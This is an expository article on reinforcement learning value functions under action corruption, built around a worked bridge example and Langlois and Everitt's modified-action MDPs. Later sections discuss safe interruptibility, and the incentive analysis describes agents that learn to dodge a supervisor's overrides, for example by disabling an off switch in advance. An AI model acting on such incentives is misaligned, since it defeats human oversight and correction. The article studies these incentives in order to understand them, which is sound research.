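# Value functions and optimality for agents whose actions may be corrupted

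## Values, Bellman equations and the gap between choosing and doing

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The theory rests on Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model sequences of decisions with uncertain results, and on value functions, which give the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onward. The standard theory assumes that the action an agent selects is the action that takes place. This is often false in practice. A worn motor may fail to carry out a robot's command, or a safety filter may replace the command with a milder one. The equations of reinforcement learning still make sense in such cases, but several that agree in an ordinary MDP now have different solutions, and it is no longer obvious what counts as an optimal policy.

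### States, rewards and policies

A finite MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward function R(s,a) and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step the agent observes the state s and takes an action a. It receives the reward R(s,a), and the process moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, what happens next does not depend on the earlier history. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes such a process as having no memory, which simplifies the analysis. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

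A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with each reward counting for less the later it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours rewards that come soon. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step. The agent seeks a policy that maximises expected return.

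A small example problem has two states, a start and a bridge, and a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, the agent can take a long route, which gives a reward of 6 and ends the episode, or a short route, which gives no reward and leads to the bridge. On the bridge it has three actions, each of which ends the episode.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Long | 6 | End |
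| Start | Short | 0 | Bridge |
| Bridge | Forward | 10 | End |
| Bridge | Careful | 7 | End |
| Bridge | Jump | −10 | End |

### The two Bellman equations

The state value V_π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q_π(s,a) is the expected return of taking a in s, whatever π specifies there, and following π from the next step on. Averaging Q_π(s,a) over actions drawn from π in s gives V_π(s).

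A return is its first reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations on both sides yields the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

Q_π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) Σ_{a'} π(a'|s') Q_π(s',a')

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what π does next, averaged over the states that may follow. For a finite MDP, these equations form a linear system with exactly one solution. Suppose the agent chooses Short and then, at the bridge, tosses a fair coin to choose between Forward and Careful. Under this policy, the bridge is worth (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5, and Short is worth 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65.

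An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state. A finite MDP always has one, and always has one that is deterministic. Its action values, written Q∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) max_{a'} Q∗(s',a')

This equation replaces the average over π's next actions with a maximum. It depends only on the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, not on any policy. It too has exactly one solution. Value iteration, a standard way to find it, starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

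With only two decisions, we can work backwards. On the bridge, the three actions are worth 10, 7 and −10, so the best is Forward and the bridge is worth 10. Short is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 6 for Long, so the optimal plan is Short, then Forward.

### Why a policy that is greedy for its own values is optimal

A policy is greedy with respect to a value function if in each state it takes an action of highest value. If π' is greedy with respect to the values of a policy π, then V_π'(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s. This is the policy improvement theorem. Following π' for one step and then π is at least as good as following π throughout, because π' picks the action with the highest value when π is followed afterwards. The same comparison holds at the next state, so two steps with π' before returning to π are at least as good as one, three are at least as good as two, and so on. As the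 number of steps grows, discounting makes the contribution of the remaining steps with π negligible, so the value approaches that of π' itself.

Suppose π is greedy with respect to its own values. The average over its actions then equals the maximum over all actions, so the equation for a fixed policy becomes the optimality equation. That equation has only one solution, so π must be optimal.

Policy iteration alternates between computing a policy's values and making the policy greedy for them, and it stops when the policy is already greedy for its own values. Suppose the first policy on the bridge problem takes Long at the start and Jump on the bridge. The bridge is then worth −10 and Short is worth −9, so Long remains the better choice at the start, but the greedy action on the bridge is Forward. The second policy therefore takes Long at the start and Forward on the bridge. Under this policy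 the bridge is worth 10 and Short is worth 9, so the third policy takes Short at the start. The third policy is greedy for its own values, so the procedure ends at the optimum. Short looked bad in the first round only because its value was computed for an agent that would take Jump on the bridge.

### Learning the values: Q-learning and Sarsa

All of this assumes that the agent knows P and R. If it doesn't, it has to estimate values from experience. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents two foundational ways to do this. Monte Carlo methods run episodes and average the returns. Temporal-difference methods update an estimate after each step, using the current estimate of the next state's value in place of the rest of the return.

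Q-learning and Sarsa are temporal-difference methods. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a). After an action a in state s has brought a reward r and a new state s', each moves the entry for (s,a) part of the way towards a target, by a fraction η (the learning rate). They differ in the target. Q-learning takes the maximum over the next actions:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max_{a'} Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

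Sarsa uses the next action that the agent takes:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ]

Sarsa is named after the data used in each update, (s, a, r, s', a'). Its update is a sampled version of the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, while Q-learning's is a sampled version of the Bellman optimality equation.

The difference matters because a learning agent has to explore. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. Suppose the agent already has the correct values for the three actions on the bridge, takes Short, and then explores by taking Jump. Sarsa's target for Short is 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Q-learning's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as if the agent had gone Forward.

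Over many episodes, Sarsa's targets average out to the value of Short for an agent that keeps exploring. With ε = 0.1, and random actions drawn evenly from the three, that value is about 8.3. With ε = 0.5 it is 5.55, which is less than the 6 for Long, so a Sarsa agent that keeps ε at 0.5 will come to prefer Long. Q-learning approaches 9 in both cases. Both answers are correct, because Short is worth 5.55 to an agent that acts at random half the time and 9 to one that has stopped exploring. If exploration fades out in the right way, the two answers coincide, and under standard conditions both methods converge to Q∗.

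An on-policy method such as Sarsa estimates the values of the policy that is choosing the actions, including its exploration, while an off-policy method estimates the values of another policy. For Q-learning, that other policy is the best one. Because Q-learning's target does not depend on how the agent behaves next, it can also learn from old data, including the logs of a system that was not a learning agent.

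### Intended and executed actions

So far the letter a has stood for both the action that the agent selects and the action to which the environment responds. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish the two. The action that the agent selects is the intended action, and the policy that selects it is the intended policy, which they call "virtual". The action that the environment receives is the executed action, and the resulting behaviour is the executed policy, which they call "empirical". A corruption rule describes how intended actions become executed ones. In the simplest case, the rule is a table of probabilities C(b|s,a), the chance that the environment receives action b when the agent intends a in state s. The underlying MDP is the one in which every intended action is executed unchanged.

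An agent's actions can be corrupted deliberately or through a defect. Langlois and Everitt list deliberate causes, such as a human overseer who interrupts the agent or a constraint that rules out certain actions. They also list defects, such as when a robot damages its own actuators and can no longer perform some movements reliably, or when engineers compress a policy to fit on smaller hardware, which may introduce errors into its choices.

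Some causes of corruption do not fit a table of the form C(b|s,a). One of the constraints that Langlois and Everitt formalise sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. If a policy gives probability 0.5 to a forbidden action and 0.4 and 0.1 to two permitted ones, the permitted actions are executed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. How the forbidden action's probability is redistributed depends on the agent's other probabilities, so a table indexed by a single intended action cannot describe it. The more general notation P_A(b|π,s) lets the executed action depend on the whole intended policy.

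Their list also includes exploration noise, which shows that the line between agent and corruption depends partly on how we describe the agent. We can treat the random moves of the ε-greedy agent on the bridge as its own, in which case it has a stochastic policy and executes it faithfully. Or we can say that its policy is greedy and that noise sometimes overrides it. The observable behaviour is the same under both descriptions, but the intended policy differs.

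The behaviour a designer wants from the agent also depends on what corrupts its actions. Langlois and Everitt hold that an agent should recognise that it could damage itself and avoid doing so. But when a supervisor overrides the agent during training and will be absent later, they want the learned policy not to rely on the overrides. The two situations can look alike to the agent, because in both something other than the intended action happens.

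### The bridge with a corrupted action

Let an outside process act on the bridge. Whenever the agent intends Forward there, the process turns the action into Jump with probability 0.3. It leaves every other choice alone:

C(Jump | Bridge, Forward) = 0.3  
C(Forward | Bridge, Forward) = 0.7

For every other pair of state and intended action, the executed action is the intended one with probability 1. The underlying MDP is unchanged from the earlier table of rewards and transitions. Executing Forward still gives a reward of 10, and executing Jump still gives −10.

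Without corruption, the optimal plan is Short, then Forward, which is worth 9 from the start. With corruption, choosing Forward on the bridge earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 on average, so the same plan is worth only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from the start. This is worse than Long, which the agent turned down at the start and which is still worth 6.

The result that a policy greedy for its own values is optimal offers no protection here. Its proof compared the actions a policy might pick and took it for granted that the chosen one would also take place, at the first step and at all the later ones. The update rules have the same assumption built into their notation. Sarsa's target contains the next action taken, and on the bridge this could mean the Forward that the agent selected or the Jump that followed. Even the table entry that the agent corrects is uncertain: after an intended Forward and an executed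 Jump, the reward of −10 could go into the record of either action. (One can also fold the process into the transitions and rewards and obtain a new, altered MDP whose actions are the intended ones.)

An agent that records its rewards over many episodes will estimate the value of Forward on the bridge as 10 if it groups rewards by the action executed, and as 4 if it groups them by the action selected. Both estimates are accurate, since the first is the value of executing Forward and the second is the value of selecting it. Short also has two values, even though nothing interferes with choosing it at the start: 9 if the later Forward is executed as intended, and 3.6 if it is subject to corruption. In an ordinary MDP, the two values in each pair are equal. Here they differ, so we have to decide which one the agent's value function should estimate.

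## Treating the corruption as part of the environment

One way to decide which value to estimate is to define the agent's action as its selection, which is all it controls, and to treat everything after that as part of the environment. A supervisor who overrides a robot's command is then treated the same way as a gust of wind that pushes the robot off course.

### Building the altered MDP

When the agent intends a in state s, each executed action b has probability C(b|s,a) and leads to s' with probability P(s'|s,b). Summing over b gives the probability of reaching s' from the intention:

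P_C(s'|s,a) = Σ_b C(b|s,a) P(s'|s,b)

The reward averages in the same way:

R_C(s,a) = Σ_b C(b|s,a) R(s,b)

P_C and R_C, together with the original states, action names and discount factor, define the altered MDP, in which the intended action counts as the action. This MDP is finite, and the standard proofs for finite MDPs do not depend on where the transition probabilities come from. It therefore has exactly one optimal value function and at least one deterministic optimal policy, and any policy that is greedy with respect to its own value function in this MDP is also optimal in it.

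Researchers working on different problems have arrived at this construction. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) studies an agent that follows its own policy with probability 1 − α and a fixed exploration policy with probability α. It calls the altered MDP a "surrogate" MDP and, for continuous actions disturbed by Gaussian noise, replaces the sum with an integral. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) considers a doctor who follows an algorithm's recommendation with probability θ and otherwise keeps to her usual practice, so the recommendation is the intended action and the treatment is the executed one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a filtered MDP in which a safety filter maps each proposed action to one permitted action,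 so C puts all its probability on a single b.

On the bridge, intending Forward is worth only 4, so the best choice is Careful, which is worth 7. Short is then worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, slightly more than the 6 for Long, so the optimal plan is still to cross the bridge, choosing Short and then Careful. If the corruption process turned Forward into Jump with probability q, Forward would be worth 10 − 20q, and Careful would be the better choice only for q above 0.15.

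An agent that does not know C can still find this plan by Q-learning if it credits each reward to the action it intended. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026, not Murphy's overview of the same title) gives the conditions for convergence. The rewards must be bounded, the agent must try every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates for each pair must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The rates then shrink slowly enough to correct early errors and fast enough to average out the noise. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, prove convergence using only one external theorem. Their proof applies here unchanged, with "action" meaning intended action. An ε-greedy agent keeps trying every intended action in the states it visits, however the corruption changes the actions executed.

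### What "optimal" now means

An optimal policy of the altered MDP earns the best return that the agent can reach through this particular corruption rule. To compare that return with the uncorrupted optimum, consider the executed policy that results from an intended policy π:

π_C(b|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) C(b|s,a)

This is an ordinary policy of the underlying MDP. If we average R_C and P_C over the actions of π, we get the same rewards and transitions as when we average R and P over the actions of π_C. The Bellman equation for π in the altered MDP is therefore the Bellman equation for π_C in the underlying one. Each has a single solution, so the two policies have the same value. (Shani and colleagues prove this for their exploring agent.)

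Corruption therefore cannot raise the optimal value. Whatever the agent intends, its return equals that of some policy in the underlying MDP, and no policy there does better than the optimal value V∗. Corruption can still raise the return of a bad policy, as when a filter replaces Jump with Careful.

The two optima are equal if, in every state, the agent has some intended action that the rule turns only into optimal actions of the underlying MDP. A rule that swaps two actions meets this condition, since an agent that has learned the swap asks for one to get the other. So does a rule that disturbs only actions the agent would not want anyway. The bridge shows both, along with some rules that do cost something:

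| Rule on the bridge | Best intended plan | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | Short, then Forward | 9 |
| Forward and Careful change places | Short, then Careful | 9 |
| Jump always becomes Careful | Short, then Forward | 9 |
| Forward becomes Jump with probability 0.3 | Short, then Careful | 6.3 |
| Forward always becomes Careful | Short, then Forward or Careful | 6.3 |
| Every choice becomes Jump | Long | 6 |

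A policy that is optimal in this sense is optimal for a particular corruption rule. If the swap disappears after training, the agent still selects Careful, now gets it, and earns 6.3 instead of 9, so removing the corruption makes it worse off. Shani and colleagues show that this cannot happen with their mixture of policies, because a policy that is optimal for exploration probability α does at least as well when α is lowered. They also prove that Gaussian noise lacks this guarantee, since in some problems lowering the noise makes the learned policy worse.

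### How much can corruption cost?

Suppose the executed action differs from the intended one with probability at most p in every state. The performance-difference lemma then bounds the loss. The lemma compares any two policies, so one of them can be an optimal policy of the underlying MDP. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state the lemma for discounted problems.

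Define the gap of an action as g(s,b) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s,b). This is what the agent loses if b takes place once and every later action is optimal. The gap is never negative, and it is zero for an optimal action. Let μ be any executed policy, and let S_t and B_t be the state and executed action at step t. The lemma then reads:

V∗(s₀) − V_μ(s₀) = E[ g(S₀,B₀) + γ g(S₁,B₁) + γ² g(S₂,B₂) + … ]

The total loss is the discounted sum of the gaps along the path that μ takes. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves this with a telescoping sum. The expected gap at step t is the expectation of V∗(S_t) − r_t − γV∗(S_{t+1}). When we multiply by γ^t and add up the steps, the term −γ^{t+1}V∗(S_{t+1}) from one step cancels the term +γ^{t+1}V∗(S_{t+1}) from the next, leaving only V∗(s₀) and the discounted rewards.

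Let the agent intend a deterministic optimal policy of the underlying MDP, as if there were no corruption. At each step, with probability at least 1 − p, the intended action takes place and the gap is zero. Otherwise the gap is at most Δ, the largest gap of any action in any state. The expected gap at each step is therefore at most pΔ, and adding the discounted steps gives

loss ≤ pΔ / (1 − γ)

The optimal policy of the altered MDP does at least as well as this one, so the bound holds for it too.

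Shani and colleagues give a tighter version of the bound for exploration noise. They replace Δ with L, the largest loss, over all states, from letting the exploration policy act once. For rewards between 0 and R_max, they compare their bound, αL/(1 − γ), with the bound αR_max/(1 − γ)², which follows from a general result about MDPs with similar transitions. The general bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The difference is largest where mistakes are easy to repair, because L is then small. If one wrong action can do serious damage, as it can near a cliff, L is large and even rare noise may greatly reduce the return.

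On the bridge, the lemma gives the exact loss for an agent that ignores the corruption. Jump has a gap of 10 − (−10) = 20 there and occurs with probability 0.3, one step after the start, so the loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.4. This is the difference between the value of the agent's plan without corruption, 9, and its value with corruption, 3.6. Switching to Careful cuts the loss to 2.7. The general bound is 0.3 × 20/0.1 = 60, which is far too high because it allows for an error of this size at every step forever, while the agent crosses the bridge only once.

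No bound in terms of p alone is possible. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level θ strictly between 0 and 1 and any number M, there is a problem in which recommending the uncorrupted optimum leaves the doctor at least M worse off than her old practice would. In one of their examples, the algorithm recommends a route through an unfamiliar state, which might represent a new treatment, for a small bonus of 0.1. The outcome is good if the doctor also follows the advice in that state, but bad from then on if she falls back on her usual habits. With a discount factor of 0.5, her old practice is worth 0.5 and the algorithm's policy, followed perfectly, is worth 0.55. By their formula, following it with probability θ is worth 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95). At θ = 0.9 this is 0.455, which is worse than her old practice. The optimal policy of the altered MDP never does worse than her old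 practice, because the algorithm can always recommend what she would have done anyway.

### When the construction fails

The construction requires the corruption to follow a rule that stays the same over time and depends only on the current state and the intended action. If a motor wears out while the agent learns, earlier rewards reflect the motor's earlier condition, and the value estimates lag behind the true values. For this reason, Oh and colleagues assume a filter that does not change with time.

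A rule may also look stable on average and still fail the condition. Suppose that 30% of motors never respond to a certain command and the rest always do. On the first attempt, such a motor looks just like one that fails independently with probability 0.3 each time. After one failure, however, the second attempt is certain to fail, because the outcome depends on whether the motor is broken, which the state does not include. A theorem of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet has the same limitation. They prove that their model covers doctors whose willingness to follow advice varies at random, provided that it varies independently from step to step. They list as unknown whether the equivalence holds when random willingness persists over time.

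When the missing variable is something the agent can observe or remember, the remedy is to add it to the state. The rule then depends only on the enlarged state and the intended action, and the altered MDP is available again. (This does not help with a rule that inspects the agent's whole policy, because what follows a given choice then changes whenever the agent revises its plans elsewhere.)

### Sticky actions

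The Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used test of game-playing agents, is an example. It lets agents play Atari 2600 games on an emulator that is almost entirely deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. To prevent this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) proposed "sticky actions". At each step, the emulator repeats the previous executed action with probability ς = 0.25 and otherwise executes the agent's new one.

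What happens to an intended action a here depends on c, the last action the emulator executed, so the screen alone does not determine it. With (s,c) as the state, the rule has the required form: the executed action b is a with probability 1 − ς and c with probability ς (if a = c, that action is certain). After b is executed, the new state is (s',b). This multiplies the number of states by the number of actions.

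The agent may not be told c, but it can remember which actions it intended. If we ignore any clues on the screen, the last executed action was the latest intended one with probability 0.75, the one before that with probability 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, and so on. Remembering the last few intended actions therefore recovers most of the missing information.

Machado and colleagues tested three agents on five games with and without sticky actions. The Brute, which records a value for every complete history of actions and screens, fell from 6,909 points to 308 on *Asterix* and from 1,432 to 148 on *Space Invaders*. DQN, which learns action values with a neural network, went from 3,501 to 3,123 and from 673 to 687 on the same games. A Sarsa agent also lost comparatively little. The Brute's version for random environments did estimate transition probabilities, so its scores probably fell for lack of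 data, since hardly any complete history occurs twice once the emulator adds chance at every step. An enlarged state restores the theorems, but the agent still has to visit each state often enough to learn from it. Sticky actions have since become a common default. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turns them on unless the user disables them. In its experiments, they usually lowered scores but preserved the qualitative difference between the two agents compared.

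### Delayed actions

With a delay of m steps, an action takes effect m steps after the agent selects it, once the environment has executed the actions already in the queue. With sticky actions, the agent can more easily correct an earlier choice. In *Q\*bert*, where one wrong hop throws the player off a pyramid, Machado and colleagues point out that under stickiness an agent can send "do nothing" before it reaches the edge and will probably be safe. Under a delay, the environment would still execute the earlier command.

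A small example shows why the state should include the queue. A cart starts at position 0, and the agent earns a reward for each step the cart spends at position 1. Actions are delayed by one step, and the queue initially holds "stay". A deterministic policy that depends only on position must select "right" at 0, or the cart never moves. But the queued "stay" takes effect first, so the cart is still at 0 at the next step. The policy then selects "right" again, and the cart overshoots. A policy that also depends on the queue can select "right" at 0 when "stay" is pending and "stay" when "right" is pending, so the cart stops at 1.

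Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, define the enlarged state as the current state together with the m pending actions. At each step, the environment executes the oldest pending action, whatever the agent now intends, and the newly chosen action joins the end of the queue. This gives an ordinary MDP whose optimal return is the best possible under the delay. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this reduction to work by Bertsekas and by Altman and Nain, and notes that it also covers delayed observations. If the delay varies at random, the state must hold at least as many past actions as the longest combined delay of observation and action, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020).

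The drawback is that the state space grows by a factor of |A|^m, where |A| is the number of actions and m is the delay in steps. With four actions and a delay of ten steps, each original state becomes 4¹⁰, or about a million, states. Derman and colleagues avoid this by using a learned model to predict the state in which the new action will take effect, then choosing the action for that state. Their method beat the alternatives in 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps.

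Some of the loss remains even if the agent remembers the queue perfectly. In another of their examples, the environment switches between two states with probability p at each step, whatever the agent does, and the agent earns 1 whenever its executed action matches the state. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, their formula gives a return of 10 without delay, 8 with a delay of one step and about 6.1 with a delay of three. As the delay grows, the return approaches 5, which the agent would earn by guessing. If p = 1, the agent can predict every switch, so the delay does not reduce the return.

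### Learning without seeing the executed action

The agent can learn the value of its intended actions from those actions, the states and the rewards, but it can learn no other value function from this data alone. Two versions of the bridge show why. In the first, the planks are sound, but an outside process turns Forward into Jump with probability 0.3. In the second, nothing interferes with the agent's actions, but the planks give way on 30% of Forward crossings, and the agent receives −10 each time. A record of intended actions and rewards looks the same in both versions, and intending Forward is worth 4 in both. Executing Forward is worth 10 in the first and 4 in the second, and the agent cannot learn which value is correct from any amount of this data.

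Outside knowledge of the rule can break the tie. An agent that knows 30% of its Forwards become Jumps and a Jump earns −10 can solve 0.7x + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 to find that x, the value of an executed Forward, is 10. This fails if the rule always turns Forward into Careful, because Forward is then never executed.

Experiments on Atari games are consistent with this view. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) describes an agent that learns a simulation of each game and trains inside it. When the games had sticky actions, the simulation learned the stickiness too, and in most cases the results were close to those for the deterministic games without any retuning. With sticky actions, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) stayed above the human baseline, but its mean scores fell slightly. Its designers suspect a component that learns by predicting actions, because the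 emulator had ignored some of the actions used as training labels. Such a component needs labels that record the executed action rather than the intended one.

Whether a learner accounts for corruption can depend on which action the designer records. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning accounts for corruption if it receives the original action, but not if it receives the modified one.

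## Value functions over executed actions

A designer can also credit each reward to the executed action. The entry for Forward on the bridge then settles at 10, which is accurate, but to value Short the agent also needs an assumption about what will happen once it is on the bridge. Langlois and Everitt compare the assumptions built into standard reinforcement learning objectives. These objectives all lead to the same optimal policies in an ordinary MDP, but to different ones under corruption.

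### The Modified-Action MDP

A Modified-Action MDP (MAMDP) consists of an underlying MDP and a corruption rule P_A(b|π,s), which is the probability that the environment receives action b in state s when the agent's intended policy is π. The rule determines the executed policy:

π̇(b|s) = P_A(b|π,s)

If P_A(b|π,s) = π(b|s), nothing alters the actions and the MAMDP is an ordinary MDP. A rule that depends only on the state and the intended action fits the definition, with P_A(b|π,s) = Σ_a π(a|s) C(b|s,a). The definition also allows rules that depend on what the agent would do in other states or, if the policy is a neural network, on the activations inside the network. The altered MDP does not cover such rules, but Langlois and Everitt's four propositions about the objectives hold for any P_A.

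An intended policy is optimal for the MAMDP if it maximises the expected return when the environment executes actions drawn from P_A.

### Maximising the return directly

The first objective, reward maximisation, is to find the intended policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with executed actions drawn from P_A(·|π,s)

A policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal for the MAMDP (Proposition 1), because the two definitions are the same. When the rule has the form C(b|s,a), an optimal policy of the altered MDP also meets the objective, so the optimal policy in the bridge example is Short, then Careful, with a return of 6.3.

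Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms optimize this objective. They try out whole policies, compare the total rewards and build new candidates from the better ones, so they need no record of intended or executed actions. On the bridge, such a method could try each of the four possible plans many times and find that Long earns 6, Short then Careful earns 6.3, Short then Forward averages 3.6, and Short then Jump earns −9.

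However, the method discards all information about which step brought which reward. Even a problem with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million deterministic policies. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data than the methods that learn action values. It was also a local search, which can get stuck at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Proposition 1 does not rule this out because it concerns only the true maximum.

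### Two objectives that leave the corruption out

Methods that learn action values work with Bellman equations instead. From here on, Q(s,b) is the value of executing b in s. The Bellman optimality objective asks for a value function and a policy that satisfy

Q(s,b) = R(s,b) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,b) max_{b'} Q(s',b')  
π(s) = argmax_b Q(s,b)

where argmax_b picks the action b of highest value. By Proposition 2, Q and π satisfy these equations on a MAMDP if and only if they are an optimal value function and an optimal policy of the underlying MDP. For the proof, it is enough to notice that P_A does not occur in either equation. They are therefore the ordinary optimality equations of the underlying MDP, and the first has exactly one solution, Q∗.

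Langlois and Everitt consider this one of their more significant results, although the proof is short. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) had already proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that Q-learning does not learn to prevent or seek interruptions by a human operator. Proposition 2, together with a convergence theorem for Q-learning, extends their result to any rule that changes actions, including rules that depend on the policy itself.

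On the bridge, the solution gives Forward a value of 10 and Short a value of 9. The agent plans to take Short and then Forward. It expects 9 but earns 3.6.

The remaining objectives start from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which averages over the agent's next action. Under corruption there are two candidates for that action. The virtual policy value uses the intended one:

Q_π(s,b) = R(s,b) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,b) Σ_{a'} π(a'|s') Q_π(s',a')  
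π(s) = argmax_b Q_π(s,b)

Proposition 3 states that the solutions are again the optimal value function and the optimal policies of the underlying MDP. The first line is the ordinary Bellman equation for π in the underlying MDP, and the second requires π to be greedy with respect to its own values in that MDP. By the policy improvement theorem, such a policy is optimal. So this objective also leads to Short, then Forward, with a return of 3.6.

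### Counting later corruption but not the present one

The empirical policy value averages over the next executed action:

Q_π(s,b) = R(s,b) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,b) Σ_{b'} P_A(b'|π,s') Q_π(s',b')  
π(s) = argmax_b Q_π(s,b)

For a fixed π, the solution to the first line alone is the value function of the executed policy π̇ in the underlying MDP (Proposition 4). This follows because writing π̇(b'|s') for P_A(b'|π,s') turns the line into the ordinary Bellman equation for π̇. The values are therefore correct, since Q_π(s,b) is the agent's expected return if b is executed in s and the agent then follows π, subject to corruption.

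The mistake is in the second line, which selects the action that would be best to execute, although the agent can only choose which action to intend. On the bridge, executing Forward is worth 10, so the agent intends Forward and gets 4. At the start, however, the same agent correctly values Short at 3.6, so it takes Long, which is worth 6. It avoids the bridge because it correctly predicts how badly it would do there. It would do badly only because it ignores the corruption of the action it is currently choosing.

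If the rule has the form C(b|s,a) and the agent knows it, a small change repairs the second line. Instead of ranking executed actions, the agent ranks its intentions by

Σ_b C(b|s,a) Q_π(s,b)

This is the value of intending a in the altered MDP and following π afterwards. On the bridge, the agent therefore intends Careful, and the value of Short becomes 6.3. The policy improvement theorem applies again because the agent now compares intended actions, which it can choose.

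### What each objective earns

The next table gives the return from the start under several rules, each of which acts only on the bridge.

| Rule on the bridge | Bellman optimality or virtual policy value | Empirical policy value | Reward maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Jump always becomes Careful | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Forward and Careful change places | 6.3 | 6.3 | 9 |
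| Forward becomes Jump with probability 0.3 | 3.6 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Every choice becomes Jump | −9 | 6 | 6 |

When the corruption swaps Forward and Careful, maximizing the empirical policy value does no better than maximizing an objective that ignores the corruption. The agent predicts that Short will yield 6.3, which is still better than Long, but it never learns that it could execute Forward by choosing Careful. Knowing about the corruption helps it decide which states to enter, but not which actions to choose once it is there.

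The size of the loss can differ greatly. Suppose Forward becomes Jump with probability q. An agent that ignores the corruption earns 9 − 18q, which falls to −9 as q rises to 1. An agent that uses the empirical policy value switches to Long once q exceeds 1/6, and its return is always within 0.3 of the best available.

These rankings hold only while the corruption lasts. If Forward becomes Jump with probability 0.3 during training and the corruption then stops, the agent that planned Short followed by Forward moves from last place to first. It earns 9, while the agent that learned to take Careful still earns 6.3 and the one that learned to avoid the bridge still earns 6.

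### Avoiding the state or changing the action

An agent on the way to the bridge can respond to the corruption in two ways. It can stay off the bridge, or it can cross and choose an action that the rule leaves alone. Langlois and Everitt give names to both. A learning method has an "adversarial state incentive" if it favours policies that steer towards states where the corruption does less harm, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. It has an "adversarial policy incentive" if it favours policies that reduce the corruption of the present action, for example by choosing actions that do not trigger a constraint. Reward maximisation allows both, the empirical policy value only the first, and the other two objectives neither. ("Adversarial" suits a supervisor better than a worn motor, where getting around the corruption is what the designer wants.)

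This classification is derived from influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect with special nodes for decisions and rewards. The corruption rule is one of the nodes, and an incentive requires two routes from it to the same reward, one through the agent's policy and one that bypasses the policy. The agent can gain by adjusting its action if the routes meet before the policy route reaches a state, and by steering if they meet at a state or later.

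*Discovering Agents* (2022), which proposes a causal definition of agency, corrects the diagram. The original has an arrow from the modification to the policy, which could suggest that the agent sees how its action was modified before choosing it. The corrected version separates the state, which is all the agent observes, from the corruption rule that shapes its policy. The paper also warns that one diagram can have two plausible readings with different incentives, and it lists Langlois and Everitt's analysis among those affected. This ambiguity does not affect the four propositions, because their proofs use only the equations.

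### Three learning rules

The propositions describe solutions. Whether a learning agent reaches them is a separate matter, and Langlois and Everitt treat it for three algorithms. In each, the agent submits a policy, the environment executes some action b in state s, and the agent observes b, the reward r and the new state s'. It then corrects the entry for b:

Q(s,b) ← Q(s,b) + η [ r + γ Q(s',x) − Q(s,b) ]

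The algorithms differ only in the next action x:

- In Q-learning, x is the action with the highest entry in s'.
- In Virtual Sarsa, x is a draw from the intended policy in s'. The agent uses it for this update alone, and it need not be the action that follows.
- In Empirical Sarsa, x is the action that the environment executes next.

Suppose the entries for the bridge are already correct, and the agent takes Short, then intends Forward but executes Jump. The target for Short is 0.9 × 10 = 9 in Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, but 0.9 × (−10) = −9 in Empirical Sarsa. When the agent executes Forward as intended, all three targets are 9. Over many crossings, Empirical Sarsa's targets average 3.6.

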